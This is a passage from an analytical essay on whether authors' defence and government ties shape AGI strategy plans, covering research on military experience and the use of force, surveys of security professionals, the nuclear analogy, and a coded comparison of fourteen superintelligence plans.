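Political scientists have better evidence on the related question of whether military service changes how people in power use force. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) recorded the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They then checked whether each leader's country had started a militarised dispute (a threat or use of force against another state) in each year up to 2001.

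In the raw figures, leaders who had never served started disputes in 14% of the yearly observations, compared with 24% for those who had served without seeing combat and 22% for combat veterans. Horowitz and Stam then controlled for factors including the country's power, its political system, the leader's age and recent challenges from abroad. With these controls, the estimated yearly chance of starting a dispute was 12% for leaders with no service, 18% for those who had served without combat, 13% for combat veterans and 17% for former rebels.

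Service without combat therefore raised the risk by about 55%. The apparent effect of combat almost vanished, because it had mostly reflected the kinds of countries that combat veterans led. Similarly, differences between AI plans that seem to come from their writers' careers could instead come from the plans' subjects.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*, Horowitz attributes the result to these leaders having had "the positive socialization of military experience" without ever facing the risk of death. He and Stam tried to rule out a selection effect, since a threatened country might choose a former soldier to lead it. The result held when they accounted for recent threats and when they looked separately at leaders who took office in a nearly random way.

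It is harder to rule out that bold people join the army in the first place. To test this, Horowitz and Stam use a survey that followed Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965. By 1982, those who had deployed to Vietnam were more sceptical of an active foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. Both groups had entered the military, so a taste for military life cannot easily explain the gap. PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure, the less hawkish* reports a similar pattern among veterans, although the researcher, Endicott, could not tell whether people who "witnessed" combat had seen it first-hand.

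None of this transfers directly to AI, since few people who write AI plans are heads of state, and writing a report carries far less risk than starting a war. But it suggests that the kind of experience matters more than the employer. A study that counted combat veterans and Pentagon budget analysts alike as having a "defence tie" could find no effect because the two kinds of experience had opposite effects that cancelled out.

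### What veterans and officers see differently

Findings for the United States alone differ. In *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, Gelpi and Feaver (2002) used data from 1816 to 1992 to examine whether the number of veterans in the American political elite, including both Congress and the executive branch, affected the country's use of force. According to PoliSciData, the United States started fewer conflicts when the elite contained more veterans, but escalated further once a conflict had begun.

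This result does not directly contradict the finding on heads of state, because the two studies measure different things. Gelpi and Feaver counted veterans throughout one country's elite and did not separate out leaders who had served without seeing combat. Their result also fits an older finding by the political scientist Richard Betts, which Horowitz and Stam cite. In the early Cold War, senior American officers were no keener than civilians to go to war, but they were keener to escalate after it started.

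Perceptions of threat may be more relevant to AI. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 work began much of this debate, thought that officers judge other states by their capabilities rather than their intentions. He expected them to want more weapons and preparation, but not more wars. Horowitz and Stam also mention survey data in which people with military experience saw China as a greater threat than other people did.

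Anyone who judges China by its capabilities will readily believe there is a race to AGI, whatever its leaders intend. If the pattern carries over, a military background should predict support for chip controls and hardened data centres better than it predicts support for attacking a rival's data centres.

Officers also trust their own institution more than civilians do. Feaver and Gelpi's figures in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* show that 93% of elite officers thought civilian control of the military was "absolutely safe and secure", compared with 59% of civilian elites. This matters for Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on officers to refuse illegal orders from a president with a superintelligence. But the figures cannot show whether officers gained this confidence during their service or joined because they already had it.

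Some researchers doubt that service makes people hawks or doves. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) treats veterans as experts whose knowledge and status make them slower to change their minds. According to a University of Michigan summary, the study tested this theory on 36,456 congressional speeches about Iraq and Afghanistan. Members who had not served spoke more negatively about the wars as their communities lost soldiers, while the theory predicts that veterans' views would change less. If the same applies to AI, an official's first view of the subject would matter a great deal, because later evidence may not change it much.

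### Officials and the public

Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis is the best evidence that officials do not think very differently from anyone else. He collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. In a typical experiment, half of each group reads one version of a scenario and half reads another. Suppose news of a rival's threat raises support for force from 40% to 55% among officials and from 45% to 58% among citizens. Support rose by 15 points among officials and 13 among citizens, so the two groups reacted almost identically to the news even though their initial levels of support differed.

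Kertzer made 162 such comparisons, and only 19 (11.7%) showed a statistically significant difference after he corrected for the number of tests. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed the data in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* and reported that the result survived many checks.

He also compared attitudes and found that elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy once he controlled for demographics. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many of the gaps come from "basic compositional differences" and not from expertise. This favours selection as the explanation. Officials may differ from the public mainly because governments recruit much more from some parts of the population than from others.

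The experiments could still have missed moderate differences between officials and citizens. If a study splits 200 officials evenly between two versions, the effect on officials has to differ from the effect on citizens by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, even with thousands of citizens in the comparison, and many real differences would be smaller.

Reacting to a scenario is also easier than writing a plan. A trade official and a nurse might be equally alarmed by a Chinese breakthrough in AI, but only the official is likely to know that American law can apply to a chip factory in Taiwan. Training could change which policy tools people know about without changing how they respond to danger, and Kertzer's experiments were not designed to detect that.

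### What security professionals think about AGI

The most detailed recent survey of this group is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It collected answers from 111 security professionals between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, senior diplomats and former White House staff.

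Nobody seems to have put the same questions to officials, AI researchers and the public at the same time, so any comparison has to borrow from other surveys:

| Subject | Security professionals, 2026 | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for human-level AI | 2032 | AI researchers in 2023: 2047 |
| Share who see at least a 10% risk of disaster | 26%, for AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | AI researchers in 2023: 38% to 51%, for outcomes as bad as human extinction |
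| Autonomous weapons | 56% would rule out lethal ones that act without human authorisation | American public: 48% oppose developing them |

The researchers' forecast comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and their risk estimates from *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The 15-year gap in forecasts is probably due more to when the surveys were done than to respondents' careers. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, and the researchers' median had already moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

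The security professionals seem less worried than the researchers that AI will cause human extinction. Most of the professionals put the chance of this happening within 50 years below 1%. The questions put to the two groups differ in wording and deadline, so the size of the gap means little, but it does not suggest that defence work makes people unusually afraid of AI.

These professionals were not eager to race either. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 2% strongly prioritised speed. Some 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed it. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which kind of AI to develop first, only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what a superintelligence project would build.

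The Pentagon's official position is less cautious. Its January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The survey was confidential, so we would expect this contrast if officials endorsed speed in public to help their careers but doubted it in private. But different people may have written the strategy and answered the survey. A fairer test would compare what the same person writes publicly and confidentially.

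Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard for AI. Respondents also criticised the government heavily, and many worried that officials lacked the expertise to check what AI companies told them. Several thought a "Manhattan Project" model would make the government depend on a few firms, and preferred sharing information with companies. None of the published figures measures support for a national superintelligence project, sabotage or chip controls.

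The sample also limits what the survey can show. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and offered each participant $150. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the answers may reflect an interest in AI more than a career in defence. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the work, also runs a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The published results include no comparison between people with two years of service and people with twenty, which would have been a first, rough test of the effect of training. Only about 14 respondents had never worked for the government, too few for a useful comparison.

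AI researchers' views vary with their background too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Reading about the dangers may have worried the others, or worry may have led them to read. Similarly, a career in defence or government may shape people's views or attract people who already hold them.

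Race framing can also persuade people who have never worked in defence or government. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons, but 53% did when asked to imagine that other countries had built them first.

### The nuclear analogy

If professional training does shape AI plans, nuclear comparisons are a natural place to look for it, since American strategists have been studying nuclear weapons for eighty years. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Much of what they borrow appears in the government-centred plans as well:

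| Nuclear original | AI version | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | MAIM | Rivals can see missiles more easily than progress in software |
| Control of uranium and plutonium | Control of advanced chips | Chips give off no radiation to detect, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are out |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International AI inspectors | Software changes quickly, and governments disagree about the risks |
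| Manhattan Project | A government superintelligence project | Private companies already lead the field |

Michael Horowitz, who ran the study of heads of state and has also worked at the Pentagon, criticises the nuclear analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, written with Lauren Kahn and published by AI Frontiers in June 2025. They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. An old AI model gives its owner very little, in their view, because the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They also argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Chips come closest, but they think controls on chips can only delay the spread of AI.

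They concede that superintelligence might be an exception, if it gave its creator a lasting lead. Most of the plans in this debate depend on that exception. People who expect a sudden strategic monopoly have good reason to think about 1945, much more than those who expect gradual progress.

Gibbons, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of a frontier lab, who can decide almost alone to release a model. She thinks the comparison is useful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, through many users whom nobody chose. Safeguards on a single decision suit a missile launch but would do little about misuse that continues for months after a model's release.

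Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, which is the kind of framing Gibbons rejects.

Other security specialists share these doubts. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In the podcast episode *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*, Ankit Panda, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses why the comparison appeals so much to people in the AI field.

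People outside defence and government also compare AI to nuclear technology. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When pollsters asked 1,001 American voters about the same sentence that July, 70% agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons and that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an AI equivalent of the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

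Using the nuclear analogy is poor evidence that an author trained in defence. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the MAIM paper, is a computer scientist, while some of the paper's sharpest critics are strategists at RAND. Nuclear training may also teach people the analogy's limits. Outsiders know the famous episodes, such as Los Alamos and the Cuban missile crisis, but specialists also know how often deterrence nearly failed.

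The same history can also support different policies. The U.S.-China commission took the idea of a crash programme from the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) used the project to argue for the value of talent and steady research funding. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from Soviet spying on the project that secrecy would not hold. He therefore opposes leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be too close behind to allow time for it.

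Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons partly because, she argues, a failed precedent can be as useful as a successful one, and the differences between the two technologies often make a comparison informative. Her best example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to a RAND analysis she cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to share the benefits of superintelligence could meet the same response.

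Governments would still have a role in the plans without the analogy. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time and room to deal with threats from advanced AI. Horowitz and Kahn would rely on technical standards and on bodies like the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They would still give governments much of the work, but assign it to regulators and standards bodies instead of people who plan for war.

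## Comparing the plans with their authors' ties

In a comparison of fourteen plans, authors' ties predict a plan's stance towards rivals better than they predict whether it relies on the state. The plans were hand-picked, some because they are well known and others because they disagree with those, and another reader could dispute how several of them are coded.

### Who the authors are

Eric Schmidt is linked to three of the fourteen plans. He chaired NSCAI, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and founded SCSP, where Martijn Rasser is a vice president. SCSP is modelled on a Cold War project. According to AI Today (2025), when NSCAI's work ended and its staff wanted to continue, Henry Kissinger pointed to the Special Studies Project he had led for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1950s, which brought together people from business, the military and universities to write reports on American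 foreign policy. Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and two others, was about AI. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* notes that the book's chapter on security assumes AGI will be decisive in politics because it can outthink and outfight people.

Alexandr Wang, one of Schmidt's co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy*, was running Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. Scale prepares data for training AI models and works for the Pentagon, and that month it announced a defence contract to bring AI agents into military planning. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, is a computer scientist whose closest link to the defence industry is having advised Scale. Scale seems unlikely to gain business from a threat to sabotage rival data centres. It had more to gain from the paper's advice on keeping the United States competitive, which includes getting AI into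 the armed forces.

Jacob Helberg sat on the U.S.-China commission in 2024 while advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Palantir could profit from a programme that spends public money on AI contracts. But Michael Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, so Helberg's other job does not explain where the proposal came from, though it may have made him keener to support it.

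Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND wrote the paper behind Mitre's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). CNAS, which published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), takes money from defence contractors and employs many former officials. Its director of studies, Paul Scharre, served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and worked at the Pentagon. He nonetheless worries about military AI, and told the podcast 80,000 Hours that machines reacting to one another within milliseconds, as they do in stock market "flash crashes", might start a "flash war" that people would struggle to control.

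Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins was a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. Buchanan and Collins (2025) set out their plan in *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in the November/December issue of *Foreign Affairs* a few months after they left government. Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises Anthropic.

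Dario Amodei's tie is through Anthropic, which he runs. It had a Pentagon contract, and its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, used to coordinate technology policy at the National Security Council, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). The contract ended in a lawsuit, but it is still a documented link. David Sacks, a technology investor, became President Trump's adviser on AI, so his tie is through his office.

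The remaining five plans count as untied. Leopold Aschenbrenner came from OpenAI, and Haydn Belfield wrote his paper at Cambridge. Barnett and Scher intended their list of about 400 research questions partly for the American national security community, but they work at MIRI. *Chips for Peace*, the plan on the list that relies most directly on a treaty, comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Spencer Ackerman is a journalist who has covered the security agencies for years, mostly critically.

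### The fourteen plans

A plan counts as tied if any of its authors, or the institution that published it, had a documented link to defence or government. It counts as government-centred if only a state could take its decisive step. It counts as rivalrous if its main idea is to beat, contain or threaten China. A plan counts as "mixed" rather than rivalrous if rivalry and cooperation both matter a good deal in it.

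| Plan | Tie | Leading actor | Main instrument | Stance towards China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Yes | Government | Spending, chips and military adoption | Rival |
| U.S.-China commission, 2024 | Yes | Government | Crash programme | Rival |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Yes | Government | Threat of sabotage | Rival |
| Mitre, 2025 | Yes | None | None | Mixed |
| Buchanan and Collins, 2025 | Yes | Government | Power, visas and security help for the labs | Rival |
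| CNAS, 2026 | Yes | Government | Denying technology, spying and talks | Mixed |
| Rasser, 2026 | Yes | Government | Review of models before release | Not central |
| Amodei, 2026 | Yes | Government | Power to block risky training | Rival |
| Sacks, 2026 | Yes | Companies | Light regulation and chip sales | Rival |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | No | Government | National project | Rival |
| Belfield, 2024 | No | Governments | Allied project and inspections | Mixed |
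| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | No | Governments | Agreed halt | Partner |
| *Chips for Peace* | No | Governments | Treaty backed by chip controls | Partner, if it complies |
| Ackerman, 2026 | No | Government | Nationalisation | Not central |

Amodei is coded "Rival", although his November proposal concerns American labs, because Anthropic has campaigned for strict limits on chip sales to China. Belfield is coded "Mixed" because his allied project would exclude China while his other proposals would include it. He would create an international agency to inspect frontier AI and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries that accept the agency's safeguards could import advanced chips. He thinks this could work because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers'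 control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

The shares are easy to calculate:

| | Authors with a tie | Authors without a tie | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-centred | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | −22 points |
| Rivalrous | 6 of 9 (67%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | +47 points |

A plan on this list is slightly less likely to be government-centred if an author has a tie. Guessing "government-centred" every time, without considering ties, would be correct for 12 of the 14.

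Ties predict a plan's stance towards China much better, but the list is so short that chance could easily produce the gap. Seven of the fourteen plans are rivalrous. If the nine plans with ties were picked at random from the fourteen, they would include at least six of the rivalrous ones about 13% of the time.

### Five problems without a plan

RAND's paper is the only entry without a leading actor. Mitre began his testimony by asking what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. He and Predd identify five problems that AGI could cause for national security:

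- it could give the first country to build it a decisive "wonder weapon";
- it could shift the balance of power more gradually, by changing what makes economies and armies strong;
- it could help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
- it could act on its own and escape human control;
- the pursuit of it could make the world less stable, whether or not anyone succeeds.

According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which summarises a talk by Mitre, progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, a crash programme might keep China from getting a wonder weapon, but China could see the programme as a reason to race or attack. Publishing safety research might help every country control its AI but also help an amateur misuse it.

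Mitre and Predd's list of five problems is useful for checking other people's plans. Aschenbrenner's project is mainly a response to the wonder weapon problem, and so is MAIM, though its authors also worry about loss of control. Export controls do little to stop an American from using an American model to build a biological weapon. It is hard to say what Mitre and Predd themselves would have the state do first, because they do not rank the problems or choose a policy instrument, and they stress how uncertain the pace of progress is.

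### Changing a few codes

Reasonable people could code several of the plans differently. Sacks has held government office but made his career as an investor, so a stricter definition of a tie would exclude him. Mitre wrote for senators about national security, which a generous coder might call government-centred. The table shows how much these decisions matter.

| Change | With a tie | Without a tie | Gap |
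|---|---|---|---|
| **Government-centred** | | | |
| As coded | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | −22 |
| Sacks untied | 7 of 8 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | +4 |
| Sacks untied, RAND's paper government-centred | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | +17 |
| **Rivalrous** | | | |
| As coded | 6 of 9 (67%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | +47 |
| Amodei untied | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | +29 |
| Amodei untied, Belfield rivalrous | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | +13 |
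| CNAS and Rasser rivalrous | 8 of 9 (89%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | +69 |

Moving Sacks alone reverses the first result. The gap in stance is positive in every row, which is mildly encouraging, but it ranges from 13 to 69 points.

Each of these changes is plausible. Amodei has never worked for the Pentagon, and this year the Pentagon declared his company a security risk. Belfield's allied project would exclude China. CNAS wants diplomatic channels with China, but it also wants the government to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. It also proposes an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

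Rasser's plan deals mostly with American companies, but the wider position of his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is more combative. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), proposes "moonshot" programmes modelled partly on the Manhattan Project so that America wins the competition with China. Whether Rasser counts as rivalrous depends on which plan the coder uses, his own or his employer's.

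Plans with several authors raise a similar difficulty. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts as tied because of Schmidt and Wang. If only the lead author mattered, and advising Scale AI did not count, it would move to the untied group and narrow the gap in stance as much as moving Amodei does. The problem is worse for collections. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied heads of state, and RAND's Mitre helped edit *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include a RAND strategist, several academics and a former OpenAI researcher. People with and without ties often write together, which is hard to record with a yes-or-no code.

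### Two ties in one article

Buchanan and Collins's article is a closer call than the table suggests. They say that Washington's habit of leaving AI to private companies has largely worked, because investors were willing to pay for what earlier technologies needed governments to fund. But they think this approach is reaching its limits. The labs now need things that only the government can provide or make easier to get:

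- **Electricity.** The United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about what Argentina uses. It added almost none in total between 2005 and 2020, while China now generates more than twice as much as America does.
- **Foreign talent.** A Georgetown study found that 70% of top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad, so visa rules affect the labs directly.
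- **Protection from spies.** Companies are responsible for their own security, but intelligence agencies can warn them about foreign hackers and help to vet staff.

In return, the companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use frontier AI. As a warning, Buchanan and Collins note that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany learned to use it best. Buchanan and Collins also want the companies and the government to work together on the risks, since officials may have to regulate a technology they did not invent and do not understand well.

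The article counts as a government-centred plan because companies cannot issue visas or run counterintelligence. But companies would still own the models and decide what to build, so the plan is closer to an industrial policy than to Aschenbrenner's project. If it did not count as government-centred, the share of such plans among authors with ties would fall to six in nine.

It is also hard to tell which tie explains a position. A former White House adviser and an adviser to Anthropic might both be expected to want a partnership between government and industry. The 50-gigawatt estimate comes from Anthropic, as Buchanan and Collins say, and faster permits, more visas and tight chip controls would all suit the company. A third possibility is loyalty to the administration they served. They credit Biden with progress on energy, visas and chips and criticise Trump on each. Knowing which president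 they had worked for would have helped a reader predict the article's contents at least as much as knowing that they had worked in government.

### Insiders who doubt the race

RAND's work doesn't fit well with the idea that defence ties lead researchers to frame AI as a race. Security agencies supply about half of RAND's revenue, yet Frelinger and Mueller describe an all-out race to AGI as a serious danger to the United States. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people will benefit from AI only if they keep real control over their lives alongside it, and that this requires enough stability among competing powers. Those RAND researchers treat rivalry as something to manage rather than a contest to win.

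Other former officials agree, including Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023. His *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), calls the premise of a single finish line and a single victor misleading, because the United States and China are taking different paths. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* goes further and recommends restraint abroad, with more attention to economic networks and less to deterring wars around the world. CSIS is one of the think tanks that Pentagon contractors fund most heavily, so a crude theory of donor influence would not predict this recommendation.

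The clearest misfit is an article that objects to the Manhattan Project model but wants a programme of the same size (Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*). Matt Chessen was a career diplomat before joining RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They give three main reasons for avoiding a secret military project:

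1. The public would not trust it. Nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, by their count, but its association with weapons held it back for decades.
2. It would turn the competition into one over power plants and data centres, which China builds faster. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.
3. It would treat AGI as a single wonder weapon. They expect something more like a general-purpose technology, which benefits the country that spreads it most widely through its economy.

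Their alternative is modelled on Apollo, which was public and civilian. It would pay for AI education, help for small businesses, shared data, safety research, energy and research into methods that companies neglect. It would also use diplomacy to keep China from seeing the programme as a military threat. Some of this sounds optimistic, since China may not care whether an American AGI is labelled civilian if the Pentagon can use it, and Apollo itself was part of a contest with the Soviet Union.

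Chessen and Martell want the government to lead and America to stay ahead. The table would therefore give them the same codes as the U.S.-China commission, although their article attacks the commission's main recommendation. These codes are too coarse to show the differences between insiders, who disagree most about secrecy, military control and how much to frighten China.

### Officials against state control

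Sacks is the best example of an official who wants the state to do less. He wants America to win, but he expects private companies to achieve this. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had called Amodei's latest proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leading companies shape to protect themselves from competitors. In May, calls from Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly helped halt the signing of an executive order on model testing. He also sided with the chipmakers in the dispute over sales to China.

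In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block risky training runs, and labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The company executive wants government power over the labs and the government adviser does not, so a coder who expected public office to predict support for the state would get both wrong. Business interests do not fully explain their positions either. Sacks has a point that a company as large as Anthropic can afford compliance costs that might put a start-up out of business, but his own background is in investing in start-ups, and a power to block training runs would apply to Anthropic too.

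People can support a state project without wanting the state to control companies. Randall Schriver, vice chairman of the U.S.-China commission and a former assistant defence secretary, defended the crash programme to Axios in February 2025. When the interviewer asked about the lack of regulation, he said it did not concern him at that point, and that he was more worried that America might be complacent while China surged ahead.

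### Outsiders who want more of the state

Some of the strongest demands for state power come from people with no defence ties. Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. He sees this as a question of sovereignty because a few very rich people control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which is optimistic given the legal obstacles to seizure and the constitutional duty to pay compensation. One of his readers pointed out to him that France paid enormous sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s.

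Ackerman distrusts the labs as much as any official does. He reports that a bill Anthropic is promoting would have regulators block the release of any model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He infers that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to do anything less harmful. That is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product does not make smaller harms legal. He and Sacks both suspect Anthropic of writing rules to suit itself, but Sacks concludes that the government should leave the companies alone, while Ackerman concludes that it should own them.

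Authors on the right with no such ties have also asked for large state programmes. In *Politico* in 2023, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation proposed a government crash programme to make AI safe, named after the Manhattan Project, arguing that the usual channels of government were too slow (Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023)). At the time, forecasters expected a weak form of AGI in 2026.

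*Chips for Peace* also relies on the tools of national security, though its author has no such ties. Under the plan, member states would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits and stop non-members from undercutting them. The Institute for Law & AI says the agreement depends on the United States and its allies being able to deny chips and data centres to states that do not comply. American officials already use the same tool against China, but the institute would use it to get countries to join, so China might eventually qualify for the chips.

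### Why the list cannot give a true rate

The fourteen plans include Sacks and Ackerman because they break the expected pattern. Including them helps show the range of views, but it also means that the percentages partly depend on how many exceptions the list includes.

Replacing a few plans with equally eligible ones would change the result considerably. If three RAND papers, by Mazarr, by Frelinger and Mueller, and by Predd and colleagues, replaced the two commissions' plans and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the share of rivalrous plans among tied authors would fall from 67% to 33%, because none of the three papers is rivalrous.

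Suppose instead that three plans by people who want to outcompete China replaced Mitre, CNAS and Rasser. These could be the SCSP memo, the case for export controls that a former National Security Council director made to the Senate in June (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*), and Chhabra's testimony for Anthropic. In that testimony, Chhabra argued that the Biden administration, where he had worked, did too little to keep America's lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. The share would rise to nine in nine. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing which plans to include, even if they coded every plan correctly.

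The comparison group is unusual too, because four of the five untied plans come from people who work, or used to work, on the risks of advanced AI. The table mostly compares the national security establishment with the AI safety community, so we can learn little from it about economists, trade unionists or software engineers. One more untied plan that kept the state out of AI would lower the share of government-centred plans in that group from 100% to 83%.

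Some of the plans are also connected to one another. Schmidt is behind three of the nine whose authors have ties, and Anthropic is linked to two more through Amodei and Buchanan. Because the nine plans come from only five or six groups of people, they provide less information than nine plans from unconnected people would.

A proper study would start by listing every public proposal about AGI or superintelligence from, say, 2023 to 2026, drawing on think tanks, academic papers, congressional testimony, company statements and opinion pages, and then pick from the list at random. One team would code the plans with the authors' names removed, because a coder who knows that an author used to work at the Pentagon may read rivalry into an ambiguous sentence. Another team would record the authors' ties from CVs, donor lists and contract databases without reading the plans.

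Two people should code each plan, but their rate of agreement alone would not show that the coding is reliable. Suppose each calls 12 of the 14 plans government-centred, and they give the same code to 12 plans. They would agree on 86% of the plans, but assigning the same number of each code at random would produce about 76% agreement, because nearly all the codes are the same. Their agreement would be only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

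The sample would also have to be much larger. If 60% of plans by authors with a tie were rivalrous, compared with 40% of plans by authors without one, researchers would need nearly 100 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would need about 200 in each group to detect a difference between 90% and 80% in the share of plans that are government-centred. It might be hard to find that many serious plans for superintelligence, and the sample would leave out classified plans, whose authors are the most certain to have ties.

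## Other explanations for the focus on states

An author's ties are only one possible reason for a government-centred plan. The author's beliefs about superintelligence might lead them to favour states whatever their career. The AI industry might have promoted the idea for its own benefit. Or the author might be right that only states can do what the plan requires. These explanations overlap, but each implies that something different would lead an author to write a different plan.

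| Explanation | What should change the plan |
|---|---|
| Ties | A new employer or funder |
| Beliefs | New evidence about AI or about rivals, even if the author's job stays the same |
| Industry interest | A change in what a company sells or fears |
| Merits | A private body that becomes able to do the state's job |

### Beliefs about superintelligence

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, thinks it will bring a strategic monopoly and doubts that rivals will cooperate is unlikely to put much faith in a company's promises. That person will probably favour a national project, threats against rivals or a blockade, even with no ties to the Pentagon.

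Changing any one of these beliefs changes the plan. If superintelligence is decades away, ordinary laws and technical standards have time to work. If coming first brings only a modest advantage, a country loses little by coming second. Someone who trusts rivals to keep agreements can propose a treaty, though a treaty still needs governments. Beliefs should therefore predict which policies someone proposes better than they predict whether those policies rely on the state.

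The last two American administrations offer a rough test, because their advisers held similar posts and faced the same rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how senior Biden officials grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The idea spread in Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. Officials tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ...". David Sacks defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

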